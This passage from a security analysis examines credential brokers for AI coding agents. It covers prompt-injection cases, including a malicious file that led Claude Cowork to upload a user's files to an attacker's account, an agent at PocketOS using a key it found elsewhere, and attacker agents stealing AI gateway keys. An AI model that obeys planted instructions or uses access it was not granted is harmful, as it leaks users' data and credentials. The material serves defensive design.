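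The test used one prompt, which its author wrote to succeed, so 96% isn't a general failure rate. But if the employee's AWS keys had been in a broker instead of a file, none of the 25 attempts could have stolen them.

### Fixing the destination outside the model

A placeholder is safe only if the broker controls where the real key goes. Suppose a customer's email contains instructions for the agent to check its settings by sending a request to `rates-test.example`, with the tax-rate placeholder in the header. If the broker filled in placeholders wherever the agent wrote them, it would deliver the key to the attacker, even though the agent never saw it. The company therefore has to tie each secret to an address in the broker's settings, which text in an email can't change.

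Where the key goes in the request also matters. If the issue tracker also takes an API key, the agent could post a comment that contains the tracker's own placeholder. The request would go to the correct address, but the broker would replace the placeholder with the key, and everyone who can read the comment would see it. Docker's design avoids this because the service's declaration sets which header the key goes in. Scarab lets agents put placeholders anywhere in a tool's input, and an approval that matches only the secret, tool and host would not prevent such a comment.

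A filter that checks only the destination address can let data reach an attacker's account at an approved service. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could send data only to approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own API. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain both hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The outgoing filter allowed the upload because the address was approved.

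Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to use every function available there. A broker that always replaces the agent's credentials with its own would also have stopped the upload, but not all brokers do this. Docker adds keys only to encrypted requests, which protects the keys from eavesdroppers, but it doesn't remove a credential that the agent puts in an unencrypted request.

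### Harm that passes through the broker

A broker that holds a powerful token will attach it to a harmful request if the rules allow that request. Hiding the token from the agent would not have helped in the GitHub MCP case. To prevent such requests during the tax fix, the broker could allow the agent only to read tax rates, read one bug report and push to one branch.

Such rules are easy to write when a request's address and type show what it will do. Database queries are harder to judge. The broker can refuse deletions, but a query that reads every invoice may look much like one that reads three. The log is of limited help afterward because it records a harmful query as an authorized request.

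Keys can also come back in replies. Some services have a test page that repeats the request, including the key in its header. The broker can search the reply for the key's exact text, but it will miss a key that the service has encoded or split. The reply may also contain a credential that is new to the broker, such as a fresh access token. Docker normally masks the tokens in OAuth replies, but a setting called "passthrough" sends the real ones into the sandbox.

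If an agent can find a working key in some other file, as one did at PocketOS, it can bypass the broker. A company that sets up a broker therefore has to remove old keys from scripts, configuration files and shell settings, and preferably replace them, since someone may have copied them already.

The sandbox's network also has to be closed. Pluto Security, which tested Anthropic's hosted agents, calls the vault their strongest security feature but notes that the sandbox has full outbound internet access by default. An agent in that sandbox can't leak the vault's credentials because it doesn't have them, but it can still send out the company's code or use any key it finds.

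### Brokers as targets

A broker keeps in one place the keys that used to be on many machines. Users of the MCP registry Smithery submitted a server's code with a settings file that named the folder to build from. The flaw was that Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the user's own repository. GitGuardian entered two dots, which mean "the folder above", and got a copy of the home folder on Smithery's build machine.

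That folder held a token for Fly.io, Smithery's hosting provider. Smithery needed the token there only to reach its container image store, but Fly.io uses the same kind of token to control machines, and this token could do both. GitGuardian used it to list 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers, and to run commands on one server with full control. When GitGuardian recorded that server's incoming traffic, it saw a customer's Brave Search key in a request. An attacker could have done the same on the other servers, even if Smithery had stored no customer keys.

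GitGuardian reported the flaw on June 13, 2025. Smithery replaced the token on June 14 and finished the fix on June 15. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

In 2026, attackers targeted AI gateways, programs such as LiteLLM that pass requests from a company's applications to model providers. A gateway brokers model keys, and Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* notes that a single LiteLLM proxy can hold keys for every provider it uses.

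On November 13, 2026, Amazon reported that attackers were using ARTEX agents to find AI gateways and steal their API keys. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) describes how Amazon learned this. From October 3 to November 5, some of Amazon's decoy servers posed as language model services. The attackers' agents used the decoys as their models, so they sent Amazon their instructions, action history and findings.

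The agents searched the open internet for LiteLLM, Dify (a program for building AI applications) and similar tools. They extracted the model providers' keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool, which paid for more searching. Most of the methods were simple. Some gateways still had LiteLLM's default master key, some had management pages with no login, and some were half-finished installations that anyone could claim. According to Digital Matters, the agents rated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value. A gateway's keys are more attractive because the company is using them, so they almost certainly work.

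Amazon's records include hundreds of targets, but Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that the evidence comes from decoys, not from victims' investigations. It shows what the agents looked for and logged, but not how many gateways lost their keys. The number of possible attackers is large, though. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November.

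Attackers have compromised some gateways. Microsoft (2026) investigated an attack in which malicious code ran inside a LiteLLM gateway and searched its environment variables for model providers' keys, the gateway's master key and database connection strings. The gateway kept keys away from the agents but stored them in its own environment variables, where they were still vulnerable. In June, Darktrace detected signs of cryptocurrency mining on an Amazon machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy". Mining needs only processing power, so that case doesn't show that anyone took keys.

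Attackers can also reach a gateway through its software supply chain. Trend Micro traced a malicious version of LiteLLM to the group TeamPCP, whose campaign began with the security scanner Trivy and spread from one developer tool to the next. The campaign wasn't aimed specifically at AI systems, but LiteLLM's role as a gateway made it valuable to attackers.

An attacker with only an agent's access gets less from a broker than from a vault. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes another Amazon decoy, an MCP server with a tool that appeared to return cloud credentials. An attacking agent chose that tool 348 milliseconds after reading the tool list and tested the fake credentials within ten seconds. A broker offers no tool that returns credentials, so the attacker would have to send each request through the broker and could do so only until someone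 cut off the agent's access. An attacker who controls the broker itself can take every key.

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design published in November 2026, would avoid this central store. Each agent would have a separate private key for each service, kept in security hardware that can't export it. The authenticator would sign the agent's requests instead of inserting a shared secret, staying within limits that a person has approved in a signed mandate.

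Ganesan's design borrows from passkeys. When a person logs in with a passkey, the browser identifies the requesting website to the device, so a fake website can't get a login that works on the real one. In this design, the software that launches the agent identifies the service. It takes the service's address from the live connection, and the model can't change that address.

The service sends a fresh challenge. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the challenge together with the address, the requested action and a counter that rises each time. If the signature and mandate are valid, the service issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key. For a risky action, the authenticator first sends a description to the person's phone for approval, and the approval covers only that action.

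The table uses Ganesan's four classes of failure to compare the design with a broker that checks each request.

| Failure class | Broker with request rules | Agent Authenticator |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets that any program nearby can read and use elsewhere | Keeps them from the agent, but a thief can still copy them from the broker | Keeps private keys in hardware |
| Safeguards that run inside the agent | Enforces its rules outside the agent | Does the same |
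| Permissions that are too broad or last too long | Can refuse requests, but the key itself stays powerful | Sets limits and an expiry date that the service also checks |
| No record of whether the agent or its user acted | Names the agent in its own log, but the service sees only the key | Gives the service a signature linked to the agent and the person who approved it |

Ganesan says vaults and proxies solve only part of the first problem. That is fair for a vault or a proxy that only adds keys, but a broker with good request rules also addresses much of the second and third problems.

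The proposal's greatest practical weakness is that services have to support it. For services that don't, Ganesan suggests that the authenticator obtain ordinary tokens through a broker and give those actions a low security rating. The tax-rate service would therefore still need a brokered key.

Ganesan has not built a full version, so there are no measurements of its speed, reliability or ease of use. Ganesan estimates that the design would have blocked three of the paper's five incidents, including s1ngularity and Shai-Hulud, and contained the other two. These estimates assume that the authenticator has replaced the keys on the machine. The design does not address attackers with administrator rights.

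People may also approve requests without reading them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic reports that users pay less attention as prompts accumulate.

### The fleet with brokered keys

The fleet of 1,000 coding agents leaks 572 live credentials a year. Suppose each agent has four credentials of its own, as in the tax fix, and the company moves 90% of the 4,000 to a broker. If leaks fall in proportion, the agents leak about 57 a year. But the broker holds 3,600 credentials, and an intruder who breaks into it may take them all. If the probability of such a theft in a year is q, the average number of credentials exposed per year is about 57 + 3,600q.

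| Yearly chance that the broker fails | Average exposed per year | Exposed in a year without a failure | Exposed in a year with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61 | 57 | 3,657 |
| 1% | 93 | 57 | 3,657 |
| 5% | 237 | 57 | 3,657 |

The 90%, the four credentials and the failure rates are all invented. By this count, the broker reduces exposure if its yearly chance of failure is below about 14%. A carefully run broker should be well below that, but a gateway on the open internet with a default password may not be.

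However, counting credentials makes the broker look safer than it is. Most keys that leak by accident may never be found by an attacker, whereas someone who breaks into a broker is looking for keys. The earlier checks against insurance and breach data suggested roughly one known breach for every 900 to 2,700 live leaks. At those rates, preventing 515 leaks a year prevents about 0.2 to 0.6 breaches. If a breach of the broker cost 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the company would benefit only if the broker's yearly chance of being breached were below about 0.2% to 0.6%.

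The company can cut the number of keys exposed by a single failure to a tenth by running ten separate brokers with 360 keys each. If each broker has an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, the average number of keys exposed stays the same, but the chance that at least one broker fails rises to nearly 10%. The benefit disappears if all ten install the same malicious update, as could have happened with LiteLLM.

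Using workload identity wherever services support it also leaves fewer keys to steal. If it replaced a third of the brokered keys, the failure of a single large broker would expose about 2,400 keys.

Brokering is less effective against agents that misuse their access. The 50 incidents a year in the earlier example would still happen if the broker approved every request. Rules that refused half of the actions behind these incidents would cut the number to 25, provided the agents had no other credentials to try.
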